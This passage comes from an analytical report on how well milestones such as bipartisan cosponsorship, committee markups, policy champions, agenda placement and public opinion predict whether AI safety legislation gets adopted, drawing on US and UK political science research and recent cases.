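The evidence on bipartisanship is more consistent, though it concerns lawmakers rather than individual bills. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues studied every member of Congress from 1973 to 2016. They compared the average share of each member's cosponsors who came from the other party with a score for how far the member's bills advanced, where the average score is 1. They followed the same members over time, so the link between bipartisanship and success isn't simply due to some members always being higher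 on both.

Members whose share of cosponsors from the other party was about 19 percentage points higher scored 0.08 points higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate. This benefit is modest compared with that of chairing a committee, which went with an extra 2.8 points in the House. The benefit of bipartisanship peaked when about half the cosponsors came from each party, then declined as members lost support from their own party. The benefit didn't shrink as the parties grew further apart.

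*The Bipartisan Path Revisited* (Dobson, 2025) found a similar pattern in 401,720 bills from 43 state legislatures. Going from no cosponsors from the other party to only cosponsors from the other party was associated with a gain of 0.16 points, about two-thirds of the benefit of chairing a committee. Few legislators could make such a large change, and Dobson also found diminishing returns. In later work, Dobson argues that bipartisanship is less useful where one party has long been in control, because its members can pass bills without the other party's help.

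Both studies found that cosponsoring the other party's bills did not directly make a lawmaker more effective, but it did attract more cosponsors from that party in return. A campaign could therefore ask its sponsor to support a bill that a potential ally in the other party cares about, even if the bill has nothing to do with AI.

None of this gives a likelihood ratio for a bipartisan bill. The scores combine how many bills a member introduces, how far they get and how important they are, so an 8% higher score does not mean each bill is 8% more likely to pass. Bipartisan support may also be easier to get for less ambitious bills. If a campaign gained five Republican cosponsors by removing mandatory audits from its bill, the bill might be more likely to become law but less valuable if it did.

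### Skipping steps

The Sunlight Foundation's *How 60,000 bills tried to become law* (2014) sought to measure how close a bill was to passing, but found that bills follow no single path along which to measure progress. Leaders fast-track some bills, while others go back and forth between the chambers.

A recent example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which loosens federal permitting rules for pipelines, power plants and other infrastructure. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026). Senators had unveiled the bill only in September, after lengthy negotiations (Neenan, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, 2026).

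Our Revolution, a group that opposed the bill, complained that it went through the Senate "without the usual committee hearings, markup, or legislative reports", according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). The Senate voted 62–33 to advance it in November. The House Rules Committee later rejected every Democratic amendment, and the House passed the bill the next day, 249–176. Jim McGovern, the committee's top Democrat, objected that the House was also being asked to skip the usual hearings and markups.

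Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, described a very different process. He said in *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) that the committee had held 18 hearings on permitting during that Congress and heard from 81 expert witnesses. Both accounts can be true, because a committee can study a subject for two years without examining the text that becomes law.

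A forecaster waiting for a Senate markup would have missed this law. The long negotiations and the 62 votes were better signs, since 60 votes are usually enough to end debate in the Senate. Republicans also faced a deadline because they were about to lose their majorities.

It is hard to tell how much the earlier hearings helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another opponent, says the fossil fuel industry had tried and failed for years to pass a version of the bill. Some of those failed attempts may have had many hearings too. But the earlier hearings could still have helped by showing negotiators what each side would accept.

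A missing step is a worse sign for some bills than for others. An ordinary bill that hasn't had a markup by the second autumn of a Congress probably won't become law, but a bill that party leaders are negotiating directly may not need a markup.

### Bills inside other bills

Bill counts also miss proposals that become law under another number. Nay notes that some bills, especially tax bills, fail because lawmakers put their content into other bills. Political scientists call these proposals "hitchhikers" when lawmakers attach them to legislation that Congress has to pass, such as a bill to fund the government.

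A single pension law from the early 1930s absorbed 283 House bills and 155 Senate bills, according to a congressional record published by GovInfo. Counting by bill number would give one success and hundreds of failures. The same record reports that 388 Senate bills became law in one Congress, 119 of them in place of House measures that committees had already approved. Those House measures would also count as failures, although their supporters presumably got what they wanted.

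Congress sometimes keeps a bill's number but replaces its text. H.R. 3590 was a short bill about housing taxes for members of the armed forces before it became the 906-page Affordable Care Act. Nay's model gave the introduced version a 23% chance of becoming law and the final version 60%, but these were effectively two different bills. The permitting law likewise passed as a Senate amendment to an existing House bill, H.R. 2347.

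Whether bills absorbed into larger ones count as successes affects both the base rate and estimates of how useful each milestone is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 1,000 bills pass on their own and another 20 become law inside larger bills. Committees held markups on 30 of the 40, 15 of the 20, and 45 of the remaining 940. The likelihood ratio for a markup is 12 if the absorbed bills count as failures and almost 16 if they count as successes, because 15 of the 60 marked-up bills that appeared to fail actually became law.

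Researchers can use software similar to a plagiarism checker to find text from one bill in Congress that was absorbed into another. Bucchianeri and colleagues considered this infeasible for the states, where they had about 1.8 million bills to classify. A campaign with one bill can search for its own language in the bills that pass. It should also check what was left out, since a larger bill might include a requirement to report AI incidents but omit the penalties for ignoring it.

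### What is a drafted bill worth?

Drafting comes before all of these steps, and campaigners can do it without a lawmaker. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, wrote model legislation for a licensing system for advanced AI. The legislation included evaluations by independent auditors, hardware security, emergency powers and changes to legal liability. CAIP also drafted narrower bills on cybersecurity, whistleblowers and planning by frontier AI developers.

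CAIP promoted its ideas in 406 meetings with congressional staff over two years. It ran out of money and closed in 2025, and Congress has not created the licensing system CAIP proposed. The group had more success with other people's bills. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to legislation they were drafting, including some that gave a safety office more powers and protected the financial independence of safety officials.

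A bill needs a draft to pass, but having one is weak evidence that it will. All of the nearly 70,000 bills in Nay's study had drafts, so among introduced bills the likelihood ratio of having a draft is exactly 1. Of bills that are introduced, 3.6% become law, and a campaign's draft doesn't reach that stage until a member agrees to introduce it. ControlAI's draft got as far as introduction in the British Parliament.

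The bill datasets cannot show whether drafting helps a campaign find a sponsor, because they begin at introduction. Testing that would require comparing campaigns that approached lawmakers with a finished text to similar campaigns that brought only an idea. A draft might also be useful years later if an AI accident made lawmakers want a bill quickly. In Britain, a well-developed text may count for more if a department adopts it, because ministers consider how ready a bill is before giving it a slot in the legislative programme.

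## Does winning a policy champion predict adoption?

A draft bill cannot advance until someone in government takes it up. Officials have time to champion only a few measures, so winning a champion should predict a campaign's success better than collecting a signature does.

The best evidence comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), which followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington between 1999 and 2002.

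### A sample that includes failures

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a random sample of everything lobbyists work on, including proposals that hardly anyone else noticed, whereas studies of lobbying often start with famous fights or bills that reached a vote. They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade relations with China to payment rules for clinical social workers.

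The team used 315 interviews to identify the major players, then sorted these players into 214 sides. A side included everyone pushing for the same outcome, whether or not they coordinated. About 40% of the 2,221 players were government officials. An official counted as an ally only if they were a prominent advocate in their own right, not if they merely agreed with a side or were likely to vote for it. This criterion is close to the definition of a champion.

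The team checked the outcomes after two years and again after four. By then, policy had changed significantly on 27 issues, modestly on 13, and not at all on 58. The sample leans towards issues that involve Congress and is now 25 years old. But because it includes so many failures, it can show how often the losing sides also had powerful allies.

### What the 78% covers

The side with more high-level government allies won 78% of the time. The side that had given more in campaign contributions, including those from political action committees (PACs), won 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of slides for a class, gives the number of issues behind each percentage:

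| The side with more... | Won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| High-level allies (the White House, party leaders in Congress) | 78% | 23 |
| Recent government officials among its lobbyists | 63% | 35 |
| Mid-level allies (committee leaders, senior agency and department officials) | 60% | 48 |
| Campaign contributions | 50% | 58 |

Each row covers only issues with opposing sides where one side had more of the resource than the other. The 78% therefore means 18 wins in 23 contests and excludes the other 75 issues. In those 23 contests, having more high-level allies was 3.6 times as common among winners as among losers. That likelihood ratio is useful, but far below the roughly 21 for a bill in Congress that gets a vote. With so few contests, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

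The figure also changed late in the project. In the manuscript that Baumgartner and colleagues submitted in July 2008, the side with more high-level allies won 45% of 31 issues. In the slides from four months later, it won 78% of 23. The slides leave out ties, which might account for the eight missing issues but not for the rise from 14 wins to 18. The team must also have changed some of its coding or its choice of issues. The published book kept the 78%, but such a large change is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

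This study counts keeping a policy unchanged as a win, and that is much easier than changing one. Some of the 18 winners were presumably defending existing policy, so a campaign that persuades a Senate leader to champion a new AI law does not have a 78% chance of getting it passed.

Most champions are not high-level allies. An ordinary member of Congress who leads on a bill counts as a low-level ally in this study. Citizen groups, which would include most AI safety charities, averaged more low-level allies than businesses did (3.2 against 2.4), but fewer than half as many high-level ones (0.33 against 0.74).

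### When the administration takes a side

Baumgartner and colleagues also built two statistical models, one for 63 sides defending existing policy and one for 107 sides challenging it. The models estimate how each factor shifted a side's chances of getting none, part or all of what it wanted within two years. Positive numbers mean better chances, negative numbers worse ones, and an asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to luck. The figures are from the manuscript, and those in the slides differ slightly for challengers.

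| Factor | Defenders | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Resource advantage over opponents | 1.24* | 0.72* |
| Each mid-level government ally | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| Administration on the other side | −3.10* | −2.00* |
| Members of Congress on the other side | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Organised interests on the other side | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Lack of attention | Not in model | 0.90 |
| Other obstacles | −0.52 | −0.34 |

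The administration's position mattered most. With other factors at typical values, defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy fell from 88% to 29% if the administration was pushing for change. Challengers' chance of winning at least a modest change fell from 24% to 6% if the administration defended the existing policy. Opposition from interest groups had no clear effect in either model after controlling for both sides' resources.

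Mid-level allies made almost no difference to challengers, which is discouraging for a campaign that has just won over a committee chair. However, the model counts only how many of these allies there are, so a chair who could schedule a markup of the bill counts the same as one whose committee has no say over it.

Neither model predicts outcomes precisely. The challengers' model in particular explains little of the variation, and one of Baumgartner's slides is headed "These models don't work very well".

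The raw counts are consistent with this. The administration pushed for change on 12 of the 98 issues, and policy changed significantly within four years on 8 of those 12. It had therefore pushed for change on 8 of the 27 issues with significant change (30%) and 4 of the other 71 (6%), a likelihood ratio of about 5. Policy changed significantly on only 3 of the 18 issues where the administration defended existing policy.

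Having the president as a champion is a good sign, at least in this small sample. But presidents may choose to champion policies they expect to pass.

### Officials join sides that already look strong

In *Partners in Advocacy*, Mahoney and Baumgartner (2014) used the same data to study why officials become leaders on an issue. They counted the officials actively working for each of the 214 sides and looked for factors that predicted that number.

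Sides supported by the White House had 77% more officials than similar sides without that support. Support from Republican leaders in Congress was associated with 85% more officials, and support from Democratic leaders in Congress with 96% more. Sides with more combined lobbying resources also attracted more officials, but an individual group's lobbying budget and PAC contributions had no clear effect. Officials seemed to consider everyone on a side, and to lead where others were already pushing hard.

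Every 100 extra news stories about an issue were associated with about 5% fewer officials supporting a given side, other things being equal. Mahoney and Baumgartner suggest that heavy coverage can be a sign of controversy, which officials would rather avoid.

A champion's support would be a good signal even if champions had no effect on the outcome, because a senator with time for two or three causes will look for ones that can succeed. She knows things that outsiders do not, such as how colleagues privately intend to vote and whether party leaders object. When she takes up a bill, observers learn that a well-informed person thinks it could pass, and they should raise their own estimate of its chances.

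Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 100 strong campaigns succeed and 10 of 100 weak ones do. Champions join 80 of the strong campaigns and 20 of the weak ones, but have no effect on any of them.

| | Strong campaigns | Weak campaigns | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a champion | 40 of 80 succeed | 2 of 20 succeed | 42 of 100 succeed |
| Without a champion | 10 of 20 succeed | 8 of 80 succeed | 18 of 100 succeed |

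Campaigns with a champion succeed more than twice as often as those without one, so a forecaster would be right to use having a champion as a predictor. But a funder who paid to find champions for the other 80 weak campaigns would gain nothing, because a weak campaign has a 10% chance of success with or without one.

Real champions surely have some effect. They can negotiate with colleagues and sometimes set the agenda, which no lobbyist can do. An early champion may also make a side look strong enough for other officials to join. The data don't show how much of the 78% comes from this, because the researchers did not record who joined a side first. Based on their interviews, Mahoney and Baumgartner believe that lobby groups usually came first and recruited the officials, but they accept that some groups may have followed officials.

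### Helping allies, and choosing them

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with champions who may already support their cause. Members of Congress care about more issues than they have the time or staff to pursue. A lobby group can give a sympathetic member research, political information and help with the work, so that leading on the group's issue takes less of the member's own time and staff. Without this "subsidy", the member would probably still agree with the group but work on something else.

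One lobbyist on electricity regulation told the researchers about spending "untold hours" going over legislation with staff in a small conference room in Senator Kennedy's office. Another lobbyist, whose campaign needed a champion and not just a supporter, complained that a close ally voted the right way but "did not twist arms". The lobbyist thought the ally was holding back because he wanted to raise money from business.

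The subsidy theory fits the United Nations Foundation's trial, in which the lobbied members of Congress took more actions. It also suggests a problem with using those actions as a milestone, because a rise in a member's champion score may mostly reflect the campaign's own work. If the campaign writes the member's speeches, finds witnesses and drafts letters to colleagues, the score will rise, but it could fall just as quickly if the campaign ran out of money.

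Having allies in government is also too common to predict much. Mahoney and Baumgartner describe a late-1990s survey in which 83% of lobbyists could name a congressional committee that supported their position, and 64% could name a hostile one. Many of those lobbyists must have been on losing sides.

Christine DeGregorio's *Networks of Champions* (1997), based on fieldwork in the House, argues that for outside groups "not just any ally will do", and that the useful champions are leaders who can bring ordinary members along. The Western Energy Project learned this during its campaign to limit oil shale leasing on public land. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a regular progress review midway through the campaign showed that the group was cultivating champions who lacked the authority to deliver the policy, so it turned its attention to the officials who had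 it.

### Which sponsors get bills through

The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman use a legislative effectiveness score to measure how successful each member of Congress is at advancing bills. The score follows the member's bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and enactment. At each stage it reaches, a commemorative bill counts for 1 point, a substantive bill for 5, and an especially significant one for 10. For each stage, they calculate the member's share of the chamber's points. They then average the five shares and scale the result so that the average member scores 1.

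Enacting a bill adds much more to a member's score than introducing one because fewer bills are enacted. Suppose, using invented figures, that all the bills introduced in the 435-member House are worth 30,000 points and all those enacted are worth 1,000. Introducing one substantive bill adds about 0.015 to a member's score (5/30,000 × 435/5). Its enactment adds another 0.435 for the final stage alone, 30 times as much.

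Committee chairs score far higher than other members on this measure. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found that chairing a House committee was associated with an extra 2.8 points, which would raise an otherwise average member from 1 to 3.8. Belonging to the majority party helps too, as it did in Nay's forecasts.

Part of a chair's advantage comes with the job, because chairs can presumably put their own names on bills that were likely to pass anyway. A chair can also lose that advantage suddenly. Republican chairs will lose their posts when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so an AI bill championed by one of them will have a much less powerful sponsor, even if that person is as committed as before.

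The scores are a reasonable guide for choosing among several willing sponsors. They are less useful for forecasting whether a particular bill will pass, because a member with a long record of passing uncontroversial bills may never have passed a bill that a well-funded industry opposed.

### Losing a champion in Wyoming

When a champion leaves for reasons unrelated to the campaign, researchers get a rare chance to see how much that person mattered. This happened during a campaign to protect the remote mountains of the Wyoming Range from drilling.

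In 2005, the US Forest Service opened 44,000 acres of the Wyoming Range to oil and gas leases. Trout Unlimited and the Wilderness Society led a coalition against drilling that included hunters and anglers, unions, outfitters and landowners. The coalition's main champion in Congress was Senator Craig Thomas of Wyoming. He died in 2007, when high gas prices were also increasing public support for drilling.

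The campaign turned to Thomas's successor, John Barrasso, who introduced the Wyoming Range Legacy Act with the support of Thomas's widow and Wyoming's governor, Dave Freudenthal. The act became law in 2009 and protected 1.2 million acres from further oil and gas exploration.

The campaign recovered after Thomas died, which suggests that the coalition and his Senate seat mattered more than Thomas himself. But it found another champion before it won, so the episode doesn't show that it could have succeeded without one. It also doesn't show how often campaigns recover from such a loss. The account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review comes from the designers of a method for assessing campaigns, who chose a success to illustrate it. Their estimate that the advocacy groups' contribution to the outcome was around 60% is a judgement made after the event.

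Barrasso was also a Republican in a Senate that Democrats controlled in 2009, so he did not chair a committee. He probably had more influence than his position suggests because the land was in his own state, and other senators may have deferred to him on it. An AI safety law would affect companies and users in every state, so no single senator could expect the same deference.

### Two things to check about a champion

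A campaign with a new champion can ask whether that person controls a step in the process, and whether anyone above them can refuse. The answers depend mostly on the office they hold:

| Champion | What they control | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| British backbench MP | Introducing a private member's bill | The government and its majority |
| Ordinary member of Congress | Introducing a bill | Committee chair, party leaders, the other chamber, the president |
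| Committee chair in Congress | Hearings and markups | Party leaders, the other chamber, the president |
| Majority leaders in the House | Floor votes in the House | The Senate, the president |
| President | Signing bills, issuing executive orders | Congress, for anything that needs a new law |

Researchers have not tested this as a forecasting rule, and the Wyoming case shows that informal influence can make up for a lack of formal power. But several of the 98 issues fit the rule well. When Congress considered permanent normal trade relations with China, the Democrats' entire vote-gathering operation in the House worked against the plan. That operation would normally be a very strong champion, but it lost because the other side had the White House and the Republicans in both chambers.

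AIDS groups wanted to allow generic versions of patented drugs for use in Africa, but drug companies with greater resources opposed them. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill. Its champion, President Clinton, put it into effect instead by executive order, which did not need Congress's agreement.

A policy that a champion adopts alone can be easy to reverse. In 1997, Clinton's Interior Department restricted the land that mining companies could use for processing ore. The industry fought the policy in Congress but had won only an exemption for one mine by the end of 1999. After George W. Bush became president, his appointees rescinded the policy. An AI safety campaign whose champion can act alone should also check who could hold the champion's office next.

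## Does getting onto the agenda predict adoption?

Agenda placement means that decision-makers give an issue formal time, such as a hearing, a debate or a place in the government's programme. Securing that time is one of the most useful things a champion can do for a campaign. It usually has to happen before a law can pass, but many issues reach the agenda without leading to a law.

### Kingdon's policy windows

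The best-known account of how issues reach the agenda is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three largely independent processes. Officials start to see some conditions as problems, often because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants one. Elections and shifts in the national mood change the politics. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to bring all three together, and it usually closes soon.

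The repeal of the US estate tax fits this account well. Republicans in Congress passed a repeal in 2000, but President Clinton vetoed it. George W. Bush, who had campaigned on lower taxes, signed a law in 2001 phasing the tax out. The politics had changed, while the problem and the proposal were almost the same. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 lobbying issues and counted seven that moved forward and five that dropped off the agenda after Bush replaced Clinton.

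Some windows are predictable, such as the expiry of a law that Congress has to renew. But renewals were only a small part of what lobbyists in the study worked on, so most campaigns have to wait for an event that nobody can schedule.

Kingdon's account implies that a campaign with a finished proposal will do better after an AI accident than one that starts drafting the next day. It is much less useful for predicting whether a particular bill will pass. Critics object that people tend to identify a policy window only after a law has passed. If a bill fails, a supporter of the theory can say that the window was never open, or that the advocates missed it.

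A fair test would define an open window in advance, list every issue that met the definition, and count how many led to a law. The estate tax would probably meet the definition, because anyone could see that the veto threat ended when Bush took office. An accident would be harder to classify beforehand, because its political effect depends on how people react.

### Competing for time

Legislators have time for only a small share of the proposals they receive, and existing policy stays in place if they do nothing. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) reports that 38% of the sides seeking change in the 98-issue study had at least partly succeeded after four years, compared with 73% of those defending existing policy.

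A campaign can fail for lack of time even if nobody actively opposes it. In the late 1990s, clinical social workers lost their separate Medicare payments for counselling people in nursing facilities. They believed Congress had left them out by mistake and expected a quick fix. They had no active opponents, and two members of the relevant House subcommittee were helping them. But the fix would have cost money, it took a long time to explain, and few patients were complaining, so Congress didn't act.

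*A Little Opposition is a Good Thing* (Magee 2019) reports that 34% of the advocates seeking change in the 98-issue study named a lack of attention as a major obstacle. Magee, who founded an education advocacy group, concludes that indifference threatens a campaign more than determined opposition does. But 74% of the sides seeking change in that study faced active opposition, which gives reason to doubt this conclusion.

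Magee's main example is a failed attempt to reform the US Postal Service, which he says lacked the active debate that would have pushed it up the agenda. The bill did struggle for attention, but Baumgartner and colleagues also describe several opponents. The delivery company UPS fought the bill, some Republicans on the committee that had to approve it preferred privatisation, and Democrats wanted to deny the Republican chair a success.

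### Is a lack of opposition a bad sign?

Baumgartner and colleagues write that "the lack of counter-mobilization is a good predictor of failure", where counter-mobilisation means organised opposition that forms in response to a campaign. They reason that opponents know most proposals fail even when nobody fights them. Fighting a proposal costs money and draws attention to it, so opponents can wait and mobilise only if it gains momentum. When an industry starts spending against a bill, it presumably thinks the bill could pass. The fight may then attract journalists and officials who had ignored the issue.

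This mechanism is plausible, but the study's numbers offer little support for the prediction. The study reports no success rate for unopposed campaigns, but the issue counts in two of its charts imply that policy changed on 8 of the 18 issues where organised interests were active on only one side (44%), and on 32 of the other 80 (40%). If a lack of opposition predicted failure, the first rate should be much lower than the second. This fits the study's model of challengers, in which neither organised opposition nor a lack of attention had a clear effect.

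One explanation is that some proposals have no opponents because nobody has noticed them, while others have none because nobody objects. A campaign to fund hearing tests for newborn babies had 29 major participants and no active opposition. It won 22 small grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each. A law to reduce needle injuries in hospitals passed both chambers with no votes against it.

An AI safety campaign without opponents should check whether officials are working on its bill. If a committee is amending the bill and the industry still hasn't objected, the bill may be uncontroversial, but if no committee has looked at it, the industry may see no need to respond.

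### When attention attracts opponents

Attention can also make a bill harder to pass. Among the 98 issues, the more visible ones were also more partisan. Nearly 80% of the strongly partisan issues reached a floor vote, compared with less than half of the nonpartisan ones, but policy was no more likely to change on partisan issues.

Parties sometimes use votes to show voters how they differ. When Republicans passed the estate tax repeal in 2000, they hoped to use it in negotiations with Clinton. If that failed, they planned to have the fight just before their party convention so they could blame him for blocking the repeal. A vote held for this reason is weak evidence about whether the measure will become law soon.

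Even a large bipartisan majority in one chamber may not be enough for a bill to become law. In 2000, the House voted 276–136 to let doctors bargain collectively with health insurers. Business groups and insurers opposed the bill, and no senator would sponsor a matching version. Senate Democrats reportedly didn't want to give the House bill's Republican author a success to campaign on while he was running against one of their colleagues. The issue dropped off the agenda after the election.

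News coverage seems to slow bills down as well. Wolfe studied the bills that became law in the 2005–06 Congress and found that those with more media attention took longer to pass, after controlling for other factors. She attributes the delay to the new participants and new ways of defining the problem that coverage brings in. Because every bill in her study passed, it can't show whether coverage also makes a bill less likely to pass. *Braking for immigrants?*, a study of US immigration policy, suggests that it can. Heavy coverage of illegal immigration slowed the bills that passed and could stop others just after they were introduced or in committee.

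Immigration is one of the most divisive issues in American politics, so coverage of a less partisan subject might do less harm. Some decisions may even be easier when the public is paying attention to something else. *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) examined four decades of executive orders and found that presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other important events dominated the news.

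### How often does attention lead to a new policy?

Two sources give usable rates for the United States. Dominican University of California's *ABC News Cites Professor Howard’s State of Union Studies* reports what happened to 1,871 requests that presidents have made to Congress in their annual addresses since 1965, based on research by political scientists Alison Howard and Donna Hoffman. The 98-issue study scored each issue's visibility by how much attention it got in Congress and the news.

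| Marker | What followed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a president's annual address | Congress enacted 23.9% fully and 13.3% partly | Following year |
| Issue with high or very high visibility | Policy changed on 19 of 34 (56%) | Four years |
| Issue with low or moderate visibility | Policy changed on 21 of 64 (33%) | Four years |

A request in a president's address is a much better sign of adoption than the introduction of an ordinary bill, which has about a 4% chance of becoming law. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Congress can grant a request through any bill. The average for requests also overstates their success in recent years. In the seven addresses from 2017 to 2024 for which the university gives figures, Congress fully enacted about 28 of 206 requests, or 14%. It enacted none of the 12 that President Trump made in 2020.

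Of the 40 issues where policy changed, 19 (48%) were highly visible, compared with 15 of the 58 (26%) where it did not, which gives high visibility a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. This ratio may be too high, because it depends on merging four levels of visibility into two, and Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship using all four. They also point out that a policy may attract attention because it already seems likely to succeed. Three of the four most visible issues on which policy changed were major presidential initiatives, so the president's involvement may have caused both the coverage and the change.

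*Media Reflect Policy the Public and the News* found that news coverage of US spending on defence, welfare and health largely reflected policy and public preferences. A rise in coverage could therefore be a sign that the government is already acting.

A floor vote is also less informative for the 98 lobbying issues than for bills in general, where its likelihood ratio was about 21. Policy changed on 40 of them, and 51 reached a floor vote. Even if all 40 had reached a vote, 11 of the 58 issues without a policy change must have reached one too, so the ratio would be only about 5. The most likely reason is that most bills have nobody working hard to pass them. Comparing a serious AI campaign with the average bill therefore exaggerates how much a vote improves its chances.

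Policy also changed slowly. It had changed on 30 of the 98 issues after two years and on 40 after four. Advocates had been lobbying on about two-thirds of the issues for at least two years before the study began. A funder who gives up on a campaign a year after its first hearing may be judging it too early.

When policy changed, the change was usually large (27 of the 40 cases). Leaders who have to choose between many problems have little reason to spend time on a minor adjustment. Magee's conclusion that bold campaigns are more likely to succeed than modest ones doesn't follow, because the figures measure how far policies moved, not how often each kind of campaign succeeded.

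Hearings are a weaker sign of adoption than votes. *How Are Politicians Informed?* covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018, an average of more than 1,200 a year, while only 365 bills became law in all of 2021–22. Many hearings are not about a bill. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, argue that committee chairs use such hearings to claim new issues for their own committees or to push a reluctant rival committee into acting. AI is well suited to this because it affects the work of so many committees. A hearing on a specific bill, held by the committee that can approve it, is better evidence than a general hearing on the dangers of AI.

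Britain is different because the government controls most of the legislative timetable. *Keeping party programmes on track* (Bevan, John and Jennings, 2011) compared the King's and Queen's Speeches with the laws Parliament passed between 1911 and 2008. It used the UK branch of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international effort to sort speeches, laws and other records into the same policy topics. Topics in the speeches carried over into laws. Over time, this link grew stronger under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour ones.

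This method shows whether more talk about a topic, such as energy, leads to more laws on it. It doesn't track individual promises, so it doesn't measure how often bills mentioned in the speech pass. That rate is probably high because the House of Commons rarely defeats government bills.

A manifesto promise is a weaker sign of adoption. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for developers of the most powerful AI models. The 2026 King's Speech announced 37 bills (Institute for Government, 2026), but none was an AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

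### Public opinion

Some of the best evidence that public opinion matters comes from the political scientist Mark Smith, who analysed more than 2,000 issues that Congress debated between the 1950s and the 1990s. According to Magee's summary, Smith found that the strongest influence on whether Congress passed the laws business wanted was the public mood, meaning how far people want a stronger or weaker government in general. Changes in mood accounted for nearly three-quarters of the difference between business's high success rate in 1957 and its low one in 1972.

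Smith's explanation is that issues on which businesses agree tend to be ideological, partisan and well known to the public, so politicians have more reason to worry about voters' opinions than they do on an obscure tax rule.

Mood predicts which way Congress will lean better than it predicts whether a particular bill will pass. If the public started to want more regulation, an AI safety bill's chances would probably improve, but so would those of housing or banking bills that compete for Congress's time. The 1957 and 1972 figures also compare a good period for business with a bad one, so mood would explain less of the difference between two more typical years.

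Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* studied a random sample of policy proposals and concluded that the public gets what it wants mainly on the few issues that attract its attention. Its chapter "Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation" (2014) reports that publicly visible advocacy had "virtually no impact on policy change".

Campaigns may get better results in government agencies. *Policy Influence*, a study of how US agencies write regulations, found that when lobbying coalitions mobilised public pressure, they were more successful and members of Congress were more likely to get involved. This may be because few people normally pay attention to agency rules, so a campaign stands out more. But groups may also save their pressure campaigns for rules they expect to influence.

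High support in a poll doesn't show that anyone will base their vote on the issue. Agreeing with a pollster requires no trade-offs, but a voter who puts AI first might have to reject a candidate they agree with on taxes and health care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 750 of 1,000 voters support an AI safety bill and 150 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a politician who backs the bill gains 15 votes and loses 30.

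Pollsters could get more useful results by asking people to name the issues that will decide their vote, without mentioning AI first, and by reporting supporters' and opponents' answers separately. Even then, people may not know in advance what will affect their vote.

### The Senate's AI forums

Senior politicians spent an unusual amount of time on AI during the AI Insight Forums of 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised the forums with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held nine closed-door sessions between September and December. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. One of the last sessions was about AI alignment and "doomsday scenarios".

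In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It contained dozens of recommendations but no bill, and left the job of writing legislation to the committees. These are some of the main recommendations and what became of them:

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Spend at least $32 billion on AI | Congress had not funded this by the end of its term in January 2025 |
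| Create a national AI research resource by law | Congress had not passed the bill by January 2025 |
| Pass a comprehensive data privacy law | A House committee cancelled its markup of a privacy bill in June 2024, and Congress passed no such law that term |
| Tackle deceptive AI content in elections | A Senate committee approved several bills in May 2024, but none became law that term |
| Consider a law on intimate deepfakes | President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025 |
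| Work out when developers should have to test models before release | Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, is the clearest success. It had support from both parties and deals with a narrow problem that is easy to explain, so it might well have passed without the forums.

An Associated Press story published by WFTV in late 2026 reports that little had followed overall. Republicans, who won the Senate in 2024, had focused mostly on innovation and made no major push for safeguards. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

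In Kingdon's terms, the senators had recognised a problem but had not agreed on a proposal, and the politics changed before the committees could produce one. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows why the theory is hard to test. In late 2023, the majority leader was personally involved and both parties were taking part, so a forecaster could easily have concluded that the policy window was open. If Congress had passed a broad AI law in 2024, people would probably now cite the forums as a textbook example of an open window.

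A forecaster could also have noticed that the forums, unlike a markup, never required a vote, so senators could attend all nine without committing to anything.

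## Do large coalitions, money and lawmakers' pledges predict adoption?

Campaigners often report how many groups have joined their coalition, how much money they have raised and how many lawmakers have pledged support. All three are easy to count, but they can keep rising while a bill makes no progress.

### Money and numbers in Washington

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) used data from the 98-issue study to compare each group's resources, such as its assets and membership, with how much it got of what it wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, which means each resource accounted for less than 1% of the variation in results. Knowing a group's budget would therefore barely improve a forecast.

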